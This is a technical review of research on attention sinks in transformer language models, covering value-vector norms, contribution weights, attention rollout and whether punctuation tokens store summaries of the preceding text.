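*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) measured the attention that NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, gives to an English sentence while translating it. Special tokens, chiefly the marker at the end of the sentence, received between 78% and 87% of the attention, depending on the target language. Punctuation received about 3%, and all words together received between 9% and 17%. If the study had counted the end marker as punctuation, as *LayerCake* did with BOS, punctuation would have appeared to receive more than 80% of the attention.

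### What sinks do for the model

The oldest explanation is that a sink absorbs attention that a head does not need. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. BOS has a small value vector, so the head adds little to the residual stream when it attends there. Guo and colleagues, cited by Ran-Milo, describe a similar head in Llama 2 7B that attends to a variety of tokens in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia text.

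Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks serve a broader purpose, which is to limit how much tokens mix. Attention mixes the vectors of different tokens, and repeated mixing over many layers can make them too similar to tell apart. To set an upper limit on how much one token can affect another, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens, then add the results. A path of three steps with weights of 0.1 contributes 0.001. If a sink draws enough attention to halve each weight, the path contributes one eighth as much.

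Researchers tested this by changing a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect through Gemma 7B. The change affected the other tokens much more when the BOS token was removed. This agrees with the theory, but the BOS token was present throughout training, so removing it also gives the model unfamiliar input, which could disturb its attention for other reasons.

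A third account is that sinks let heads concentrate on nearby tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that heads with a strong sink give most of their remaining attention to close neighbours. They trained models in the style of Llama 2 7B on 100 billion tokens and changed which positions counted towards the training objective. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46% when positions 1 to 4,096 counted to 13% when they left out the first 1,024. They infer that the first token gives a model an easy way to ignore distant text when it must also make predictions from short contexts.

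The theory that sinks limit mixing and the theory that they help heads focus on nearby words make different predictions about long texts. If sinks protect against too much mixing, training on longer texts should strengthen them, and Barbero and colleagues report that it does. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that raising the maximum length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens left the share of sink heads at 46%, and that removing short contexts almost eliminated sinks in some runs. The latter result is hard to reconcile with a need for sinks in long texts. But a head that ignores distant words also mixes less, so the same sink can both limit mixing and help the head focus on nearby words.

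It is also unsettled whether sinks hold information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the view that a sink is an empty position with the view that a model stores information there and retrieves it later. A BOS token in a left-only model cannot hold information about the text, but a full stop that becomes a sink could have gathered some from the preceding words before its massive activations appeared.

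### Whether a model needs sinks

Ran-Milo proves that sinks are necessary for a task much like the apostrophe head's. At a trigger token, the model must output the average of the vectors so far, and everywhere else it must output zero. If a single softmax head spread its attention over ordinary tokens where it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero, and the head could not output the required average at the trigger. At those positions, it must instead attend to a sink, a token that contributes nothing to the output.

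For models with several layers, the proof shows only that at least one layer must have a sink, at one or more positions. The proof also depends on attention weights that sum to a fixed total. Ran-Milo shows that attention without this rule, in which negative scores become weights of zero, solves the task with no sink.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested how changes to the design or training of their 7B model affect language modelling. The table shows some of their results.

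| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, set by the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, same for all inputs | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training only on positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

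The second and third rows show that a model can have sinks without massive activations of the usual size. This is consistent with the experiment in which removing the large values from Llama 3 8B removed its sink, because a trained model depends on the mechanism it has learned, and a model trained under other conditions can learn a different one.

The gates follow a 2025 design by Qiu and colleagues. Sinks almost disappear when the current vector sets the gate. They remain when the gate is the same for every input and so cannot switch a head off just for the inputs where the head has nothing to add. This is good evidence that ordinary models use sinks to switch heads off. It also fits the proof, which covers models that have no other way to produce zero.

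The last row is more surprising because that model used ordinary softmax attention without a gate. Few of its heads had a sink, yet its perplexity was as good as the baseline's. The proof still holds for its own task, but predicting text evidently does not require most heads to perform that task. But perplexity is an average over many predictions, so it could hide worse results on the rare ones that depend on a head adding almost nothing to the output.

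Sinks also become more common as training improves a model. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training text to 200 billion tokens, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46% to 63%, and perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.5. A strong sink in an ordinary design therefore doesn't mean that the model was poorly trained.

An alternative to a gate is to give each head a place outside the text to send unused attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. Attention that would otherwise go to the first token can go to the learned key, so a graph of attention by token type for such a model would need a separate category for that key.

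## How much information a high attention weight carries

Clark and colleagues proposed that the heavy attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, used when a head's function does not apply. For example, in the layer-8 head that links direct objects to their verbs, most non-nouns attend to [SEP].

[SEP] attends almost only to itself and the other [SEP], which fits this proposal because it leaves [SEP] with little to pass on. A second test used the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. From layer 5, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradient for that attention becomes very small, so a little more or less attention to [SEP] hardly affects the predictions.

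The gradient for one weight is a dot product:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}}=g_i\cdot f_j$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $f_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ after multiplication by the output matrix, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position $i$. The result is small if $f_j$ is short, if $f_j$ points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss, or if the head's output at position $i$ hardly affects the loss. The gradient test alone cannot show which of these applies to [SEP].

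### Weight times vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of $f_j$ directly. Applying the output matrix $W_O$ to each value vector before the head adds them up gives the same result as applying it to the sum:

$$y_i=\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}v_j\Big)W_O=\sum_j a_{ij}f_j,\qquad f_j=v_jW_O$$

The contribution of token $j$ is therefore the vector $a_{ij}f_j$, whose length is the weight times the length of $f_j$. Norm-based analysis measures contributions by this length. The table shows an invented example of a head with three tokens.

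| Token | Weight | Length of $f_j$ | Weight × length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 15% |
| "sport" | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 57% |
| "Japan" | 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 | 28% |

The BOS token has 16 times the weight of "Japan" but contributes about half as much. Such reversals happen only when the tokens' value vectors differ greatly in length. In an average BERT head, the standard deviation of these lengths is only 22% of their mean, so length will rarely overturn a large difference in weight between two ordinary words.

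Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 of the Wikipedia passages from the earlier BERT study through the model. [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas again had large weights, but their contributions were generally small. The table shows the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector across all heads and layers.

| Tokens | Correlation |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
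| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

Heads that give [SEP] a lot of weight tend to have a short vector for it, which supports the proposal that attending to [SEP] is a no-op. The tendency is much weaker for full stops and commas, so researchers have less reason to dismiss attention to punctuation than attention to [SEP].

Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between rarity and vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. The second figure is low partly because the markers, full stops and commas are common and receive heavy attention. Without them, rarity has a correlation of 0.28 with weight and 0.69 with length. Function words are mostly more common than content words, so a graph of raw weights probably understates how much more BERT takes from content words than from function words. The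 study did not separate the two groups.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on translation. They trained a German-to-English model and compared its attention with human annotations of which German word corresponds to which English word. They matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with weighted vectors. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Some of the weight-based mistakes came from the end-of-sentence marker, which had high weights but short vectors.

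### Sinks have short value vectors in newer models too

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one from the same head in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The median ratio of the first length to the second was between 0.05 and 0.30. A sink with 16 times the weight of an ordinary word would contribute 0.8 times as much as the word at a ratio of 0.05, and 4.8 times as much at 0.30. A sink can therefore contribute more than any single word even after the correction for vector length.

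Sinks have short value vectors even when they are not the first token. In one text given to Llama 2 7B Chat, Wong and colleagues found much shorter value vectors at both sinks, the 1st and 11th tokens. In DeepSeek-14B, tokens that become sinks at layer 22 have value vectors of ordinary length before that layer and short ones after it. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, whose sinks move as the text is filled in. The average value vector length in LLaDA was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens, and in Dream it was 3.15 for sinks and 7.79 for other tokens.

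*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the pattern in a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task. After certain trigger characters, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. Everywhere else, the next character depended only on the current one, so the feed-forward step could predict it alone. The model's single head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the BOS token elsewhere, and the BOS token had the shortest value vector. This is clearer evidence for a no-op than the BERT results, because the task determines where the head is needed.

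Guo and colleagues also showed that the high weight and the short vector reinforce each other during training. A short vector makes the BOS token a harmless place for unneeded attention, and the more attention the token receives, the more the model gains by shortening the token's vector further. They found the same dynamics in the training of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

Changing the training objective also suggests that a high attention weight can carry little information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes an eight-layer model that gave the first token 31.6% of its attention when trained to predict at every position, and 4.9% when trained only on the final answer. Its recall was about the same, at 32.0% and 33.3% respectively. A model that must predict at every position has many more cases where a given head has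 no useful information to add.

Attention sinks tend to have short value vectors, but not always, so researchers should measure the vectors' lengths in each model. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

### What the correction would do to the curves by token type

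Wu and colleagues and Kobyzev and colleagues built their curves from attention weights alone. A search found no study that redraws such a curve for a large model with vector lengths included, but a calculation can show how much including them might matter. The table uses the invented row from earlier, in which the BOS token receives 0.70 of the attention, with the BOS token's vector shortened and all the others kept at equal length.

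| Length of BOS vector relative to others | Punctuation, with BOS | Content words | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as raw weights) | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.30 | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 60% | 18% |

Punctuation leads at a ratio of 0.30, while content words lead at 0.15. Both ratios are within the range Mudarisov and colleagues measured. In Llama 2, the BOS token becomes a sink at layer 2, so the correction could change the ranking in most of layers 0 to 4, where punctuation appears to dominate.

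The correction also affects how to read a rise in content words' share. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, treat the sink's value vector as zero and write the head's output as

$$o_i\approx(1-a_{i,\text{sink}})\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}\tilde a_{ij}v_j$$

where $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the other weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The factor in front works like a volume control. If a weaker sink doubles this factor, the head takes twice as much from every word even though its preferences among the words have not changed. A rise in content words' share that comes only from a weaker sink is therefore still a real increase in what the head takes from them. It just isn't specific to content words.

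### Contributions can cancel

The length of a sum of vectors depends on their directions as well as their lengths. In the three-token example, "sport" and "Japan" contribute vectors of length 0.60 and 0.30. Their sum has length 0.90 if they point the same way, 0.67 if they are at right angles, and 0.30 if they point in opposite directions.

In long texts, many different sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same output. This happens in BERT with a text of 128 tokens, because its value vectors have only 64 entries per head. Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for short inputs and does not account for vectors that have a small magnitude.

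Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by measuring how far each token's vector extends along the output:

$$c_{ij}=a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f_j\rVert}{\lVert y_i\rVert}\cos\theta_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $f_j$ and the output $y_i$. The values sum to 1, and a token has a negative value if its $f_j$ points away from the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average but accounted for only 0.142 of the contribution. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.632 and 0.243.

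They also tested how well the attention weight predicts this contribution in the 8B model. The weight explained 8% of the variance for the first token and 45% for all other tokens. For those other tokens, multiplying the weight by vector length raised the figure to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. A high weight is therefore a fair but incomplete sign that an ordinary word contributes a lot, but it indicates almost nothing about the first token's contribution.

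Cunningham and Cirone tested whether contribution weights, their measure, identify important tokens. They ranked tokens by contribution weight and by three simpler measures, then set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in four models. Removing the tokens ranked highest by contribution weight did the most damage, and removing those ranked highest by raw attention weight did the least. The comparison somewhat favours contribution weights, because setting a value vector to zero removes exactly what they measure. The main test also excluded attention sinks.

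The first token's small contribution may still have a function. Its vector points slightly against those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank that vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose steadily. They concluded that sinks suppress information by cancelling small contributions from many irrelevant tokens.

In a similar experiment on Qwen3 models, Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero after the model had processed the prompt. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks.

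| Heads where the vector was set to zero | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.36 | 66.91 |
| Heads that give the first token over 75% of their attention | 70.38 | 67.09 |
| All heads | 64.10 | 65.90 |

They describe the loss in the last row as negligible, but the 8B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. The model evidently uses the first token's value vector, but not in the heads that attend to that token most. The no-op proposal is therefore consistent with the rise in perplexity that Cunningham and Cirone observed when they changed the vector in every head of the affected layers.

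### The residual stream and later layers

The model adds each head's output to the vector already in the residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors entering BERT's layers have an average length of about 20, so a contribution of length 0.60 changes one only slightly. The model then normalises the sum, which rescales every contribution. In a 2021 follow-up, the same group extended norm-based analysis to the residual stream and normalisation.

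To trace information through several layers, Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020. The method averages the attention weights of a layer's heads into a matrix $A$, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results for all layers:

$$R=\tilde A_L\cdots\tilde A_2\tilde A_1,\qquad \tilde A=\tfrac12(A+I)$$

Suppose a comma gives "Japan" a weight of 0.6 in layer 1, and the final position gives the comma 0.4 in layer 2. Rollout halves each weight to account for the residual connection, so this path adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the estimated influence of "Japan" on the final position. Rollout can therefore assign influence to a word whose information travels through punctuation, which a graph of single-layer weights would miss.

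Rollout uses only attention weights, however, so it exaggerates the influence of sinks. If every position gives the BOS token an attention weight of 0.70 in every layer, each layer moves 35% of the influence still attributed to other tokens to the BOS token. None of it returns, because the BOS token attends only to itself. After ten layers, rollout attributes 98.7% of the influence to a token that carries no information about the text.

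Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà replaced the weights with the distance between each token's vector and the attention output. Cunningham and Cirone object that distance cannot distinguish tokens that reinforce the output from tokens that oppose it. Neither rollout nor the distance measure includes the feed-forward steps, which can amplify a small contribution or leave a large one with no effect.

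### Why removing an almost empty token can do damage

A token that contributes almost nothing still receives attention weight, and removing it redistributes that weight among the other tokens. The table shows the effects of different changes to the three-token example. It assumes that the vectors for "sport" and "Japan" point in the same direction, and the last column leaves out the BOS token's small contribution.

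| Change | Weight on BOS | Weight on "sport" | Weight on "Japan" | Length of output from the two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Set BOS value vector to zero | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Remove "Japan" | 0.84 | 0.16 | – | 0.63 |
| Remove BOS | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.50 |

Removing the BOS token makes the output vector from the words five times as long, even though the token contributed less than either word. A head that was nearly inactive becomes fully active. This is probably one reason why dropping the first four tokens of a text harmed Llama 2 13B's performance so much in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. The gradient test on BERT could not detect this effect, because it varies one weight slightly and holds the others fixed.

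The same mechanism explains why removing entire heads can harm a model less than removing the token they attend to. Fu and colleagues cite two studies that switched off more than 25% of a model's heads without reducing accuracy. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the BOS token can badly degrade a model that was trained with it. A head that attends mainly to the BOS token has an output close to zero, so deleting the head changes little. If the token is deleted instead, the head adds information that it would normally leave out.

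The damage done by removing a token depends on which tokens receive the freed weight. If the scores stay the same, removing a token can only increase the weight of each remaining one, as Ran-Milo shows in a step of a proof. The increase is proportional to the weight each token already has, so a second sink receives most of the freed weight. *VisiPruner* (2025) gives an example from a model that processes images and text. When image tokens that acted as sinks, with a total weight of 0.053, were removed, the sinks in the text gained 0.051 and ordinary tokens gained almost nothing.

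The blocking experiments on Llama 2 redistributed attention weight in the same way. Blocking punctuation, including the BOS token, increases how much a head takes from all the words. Blocking content words moves most of their weight to the BOS token and reduces the head's output. Setting the value vectors of punctuation marks to zero, with all attention weights unchanged, would test more directly how much information punctuation supplies.

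## What is stored at punctuation marks

In a left-only model, a comma or full stop can attend to every word before it. Its vector could therefore hold a summary of the clause it closes, and later tokens could attend to that summary instead of the individual words. If so, heavy attention to punctuation would pass on meaning, unlike attention to a sink, which passes on almost nothing.

The two accounts predict different results for a given mark.

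| Measurement or change | If the mark is a sink | If it holds a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Length of its value vector | Short | Ordinary |
| Difference between texts | Almost none | Large |
| Replace its vector with that mark's average over many texts | Little effect | Worse answers |
| Replace its vector with one from another text | Little effect | Answers that fit the other text |
| Delete the mark or set its vector to zero | Damage | Damage |

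The result in the last row does not distinguish between the accounts, because deleting an attention sink also does harm. Experiments that keep the punctuation mark in place and change what it stores are more informative.

Both accounts can be true within one model. In Llama 2 7B, only the first full stop or line break has massive activations, so commas and later full stops could still hold summaries. In DeepSeek-14B, some tokens behave normally up to layer 22 and then become sinks, so a mark could collect information in earlier layers and supply little in later ones. A mark's value vector can also be short in one head and long in another.

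### Sentiment at commas and full stops

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) gives the first clear case of a summary stored at punctuation. It studies how GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of left-only models, represent whether a text is positive or negative. In one test, Pythia 2.8B read stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model then had to continue "John feels very", and the researchers measured how strongly it preferred "excited" to "nervous" or the reverse.

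Several heads attended mainly to the comma after a phrase such as "John hates parties", and less to the words in the phrase. The pattern held when Tigges and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, so the comma was not just receiving attention while adding little to those heads' output. They then replaced value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preference and kept all attention weights fixed.

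| Value vectors replaced | Change in the model's preference |
|---|---|
| Words and commas | −75% |
| Words only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas contributed about as much as the words. Because the weights were fixed, redistributed attention cannot explain the result.

The model relied more on punctuation when more text followed it. Tigges and colleagues ended each preference with a full stop, added irrelevant text after it, and divided the effect of replacing the full stops by the effect of replacing the words of the preferences. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. Prompts as short as the TruthfulQA questions may therefore show little of this reliance on punctuation.

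The researchers also tested one-sentence film reviews, using only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly. They had found a single direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative text. Removing that direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it from commas alone reduced accuracy to 82%. They concluded that commas carry nearly half of the sentiment information the model uses. The study's other measure was the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. This gap fell by 71% when the direction was removed from every token and by 18% when it was removed from commas alone, so by this measure the commas' share is only about a quarter.

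Replacing each comma's entire vector with the average comma vector reduced accuracy to 81%. This drop is strong evidence against treating these commas as sinks, because accuracy did not change when Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations of Llama 2 7B with their averages.

Models also store summaries at words. In reviews of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", GPT-2 small collects sentiment at the second "movie". In the party stories, Pythia also collects it at the repeated name "John" and at "feels".

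### How much of the text one vector holds

Sentiment is a single property, and a mark might hold much more. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how well the text before a token can be reconstructed from that token's vectors alone. Their method combines the token's vectors from all layers into one vector $e_i$ and passes it to a trainable copy of the model, which learns to reproduce the preceding tokens $w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}$. The score is

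$$C_i=-\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

A lower score means that the vectors hold more of the earlier text. On fragments of Wikipedia, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average scores in OPT, Phi and Llama models, while nouns had some of the highest. A noun's vector also has to represent the noun itself, which the score does not measure, so nouns do not necessarily carry less meaning overall. Because the method combines all layers, it cannot show at which layers the earlier text is available.

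Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted common tokens from the prompts of two benchmarks, MMLU and BABILong. BABILong prompts contain up to 4,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text, with the facts needed for the answer scattered through it. The table gives the average accuracy of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Stop words are very common function words.

| Deleted tokens | MMLU | BABILong |
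|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stop words | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Stop words and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Tokens that GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Deleting punctuation did more harm on BABILong, which fits the finding that Pythia relies more on full stops over longer distances. But although determiners held the most context in the reconstruction test, deleting articles did little harm on either benchmark. Evidently, a vector can hold a lot of context that the model does not need to read from that position.

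Deleting tokens also changes the text. A question without its prepositions can become ambiguous, which may explain much of the damage from deleting stop words. Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking GPT-4o to delete only tokens that did not affect the meaning, and accuracy still fell. But the shortened text is unlike ordinary prose, and the study did not delete an equal number of content words for comparison. It also did not test commas separately, although its abstract lists them among the tokens whose removal lowers performance.

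A summary of a sentence must record more than which words occurred, since "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same ones. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether the vector at a full stop also records the role of each word. They approximated the vector $E$ with an equation:

$$E\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

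Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word and $r_i$ is a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first vector by every entry of the second, so "dogs" as subject gives a different result from "dogs" as object. The learned matrix $W$ and vector $b$ convert the sum to the form the model uses.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to models' representations at full stops after lists of nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and more complex sentences. They report this kind of structure in all seven language models they tested, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They also edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

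### Zeroing and swapping punctuation in three models

Chauhan and colleagues tested whether models depend on the information stored at punctuation marks. They trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion on RuleTaker, a set of logic puzzles whose answers are True, False or Unknown. An example is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" This training raised the models' accuracy from between 27% and 45% to between 93% and 96%.

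In one experiment, the researchers set the vectors of all full stops and question marks to zero in a single layer, and called punctuation necessary in that layer if accuracy fell sharply. In the reverse experiment, they kept only those vectors, set all the others to zero, and called punctuation sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is necessary and sufficient |
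|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | First and last | 1 of 24 (the first) |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

The late-layer result in GPT-2 comes from the question mark, which is necessary and sufficient by itself in layers 7 to 11. The prompt ends with the question, so the question mark is probably the last token, and a left-only model normally produces its answer at the last position. Chauhan and colleagues do not state which position they read the answer from. If it was the question mark, the late result is nearly inevitable, because no attention step follows the last layer. By then the final position must hold everything that determines the answer, so setting it to zero must destroy the answer. An ordinary word in that position would give the same result, so layers 7 to 11 would show when GPT-2 has finished collecting the information that determines its answer, but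 nothing specific to punctuation.

DeepSeek fits this explanation less well because punctuation in its last layer is sufficient but not necessary. This can happen only if the answer depends on several positions or the researchers made the change before the final attention step.

The results for full stops in GPT-2 are also difficult to interpret. Full stops are necessary in layers 0 to 4 and sufficient by themselves in layer 7. Chauhan and colleagues take this as a sign that information moves from the full stops to the question mark in layer 7. But the full stops in the example come before the question, so a model that keeps only their vectors has no information about the question. High accuracy in layer 7 would need another explanation, such as facts and rules that give away the answer, or questions that themselves end in a full stop.

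Zeroing can also disturb the model in ways that have little to do with lost information. When the researchers zeroed the full stops in GPT-2's layer 4, accuracy was high if the question mark was one of the few tokens left, and it fell as they restored more of the others. They suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. Whatever the cause, accuracy in this experiment does not simply measure how much information remains.

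A swap test gives better evidence about full stops. Chauhan and colleagues took a text beginning "Dave is nice." and replaced the vector at its first full stop with the corresponding vector from a text beginning "Ben is purple." They then asked the model, "Is Ben purple?" If it answers yes, the vector at the full stop must have carried that fact.

In GPT-2, swapping the full stop had its highest success rate at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the success rate was just above 20% in the first layers, jumped to about 60% at layer 4 and then returned to 20%. In Gemma, it hardly changed across layers. Swapping the words of the first sentence instead worked well in the earliest layers, but its success rate dropped sharply around the layer where swapping the full stop worked best. It is likely that the full stop has collected the sentence's content by layer 4 and that later positions read it soon afterwards.

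The swap shows that these models can read a fact from a full stop. It does not show that they normally rely on the full stop, because the original words are usually available too. Setting punctuation to zero in DeepSeek's layer 4 did not cause a large drop in accuracy, so that model could apparently get the information elsewhere.

Chauhan and colleagues also swapped content words inside rules. In "If Dave is nice then he is happy", replacing the vector at "happy" changed GPT-2's answer as intended about 50% of the time in the first layer but only about 5% by layer 6, so that position no longer determined the answer by the middle of the network. For rules such as "All blue things are nice", the success rate stayed at about 40% or more in every layer of all three models. The researchers take this to mean that the models return to the predicate throughout. But a swap after the last attention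 step cannot affect an answer read from a later position, so a 40% rate at that depth must come from answers that would have matched anyway.

The researchers suggest that the models differ because a short context window encourages a model to compress text early. GPT-2, with a window of about 1,000 tokens, fits this explanation. DeepSeek and Gemma do not, because DeepSeek responded more than Gemma although its window is twice as long (16,000 tokens compared with 8,000). In the published version, *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (2026), the researchers note that they zeroed only punctuation. Without the same test on nouns or verbs, the results cannot show that punctuation is special, even in GPT-2.

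### The function token hypothesis

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, extended the idea of a summary to function tokens. They define these as the 122 most common tokens, which include punctuation marks and line breaks and together make up 40% of a large training corpus. They propose that function tokens reactivate the features of the context that best predict the next token, and that during training a model learns most of its features by predicting the content tokens that follow function tokens.

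Their main evidence came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into a few active features from a very large set. They ran about 5 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and recorded every feature that each token activated at least once. The table shows the share of features that the most common tokens activated.

| Tokens | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23% | 51% | 37% |
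| Full stop and comma | 32% | 62% | 50% |
| Ten most common tokens | 49% | 76% | 68% |

This count favors common tokens because a single activation is enough for a feature to be counted. Suppose a feature is active at one in 100,000 occurrences of a token. If the token occurs 200,000 times, there is an 86% chance of seeing the feature at least once, but if it occurs 100 times, the chance is 0.1%. A fair comparison would use the same number of occurrences of each token.

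But frequency cannot explain the differences between layers, because the texts were the same at each layer. The full stop covered more than twice as many features at layer 20 as at layer 9, so its vector probably varies more with context in the middle of the network than in earlier layers. Differences between the autoencoders could also contribute, for example if the one for layer 20 activates more features for every token.

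Zhang and colleagues also followed individual features through a prompt. In "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?", a feature for speaking Chinese became active at "Chinese", and one for Russia at "Russia". Function tokens such as the colon, "the" and the line break then carried these features forward or activated them again. When the researchers activated the Chinese feature at the final line break of "Where is Mount Fuji?", the model answered in Chinese. Activating the Russia feature there changed the answer to "Russia".

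This experiment has the same weakness as the one on the final question mark. The line break was the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer, so adding a feature there would probably affect the answer whatever the token was. A test at an earlier comma or full stop would be more informative.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models from scratch, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. Prediction error was highest for content tokens that follow function tokens, at 4.27 in the larger model, compared with 3.08 for content tokens that follow other content tokens. They argue that this difficulty forces function tokens to gather context. But some of the gap reflects the language itself, because many nouns can follow "the", while the second piece of a split word is often obvious. Both errors were also 0.61 lower in the larger model than in the smaller one,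 so the gain from size was not specific to predictions after function tokens.

Dangal and Shakya later tested the hypothesis on smaller models. They replaced the punctuation before a target word with line breaks and measured how much the word's probability fell, then did the same with an equal number of random content tokens. Replacing punctuation lowered the probability more than replacing content tokens at one of 21 distances in Llama 3.2 1B, and at none of the 20 distances in GPT-2 or the 21 in OPT-1.3B. Replacing prepositions lowered it more than replacing content tokens at 16 of 21 distances in OPT-1.3B.

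The punctuation result is weaker evidence against a special role for punctuation than it seems. A line break is one of the most common function tokens in the corpus Zhang and colleagues used, so it could hold the same summary as the mark it replaced.

In a second experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas between neighbouring content words, where a clause might end. At a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered the probability GPT-2 gave the target word by 0.007, while inserting random content tokens lowered it by 0.029. The random tokens also went into random places, so the difference may be due to position as much as to the commas themselves. Extra attention to function tokens also brought no overall gain. Dangal and Shakya infer from these results that function tokens matter because of what their vectors hold.

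### When attention to punctuation carries meaning

In the party stories given to Pythia, the commas held the information that John loves or hates parties. A graph of attention by token type would count attention to those commas as attention to punctuation. Wu and colleagues assumed that punctuation supplies structure and content words supply meaning when they named the first two stages of Llama 2 "structural encoding" and "semantic grounding", but that assumption fails in these stories.

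For Llama 2, the objection applies mainly to the middle layers. In layers 0 to 4, most attention to "punctuation" probably goes to the BOS token, which cannot hold anything about the question. The question mark has also had few layers in which to collect information. In layers 5 to 16, the question mark could hold a summary of the whole question. If it does, attention to it is as semantic as attention to "Japan". Replacing the question mark's vector with the average question-mark vector, one layer at a time, would show whether Llama 2 uses such a summary.

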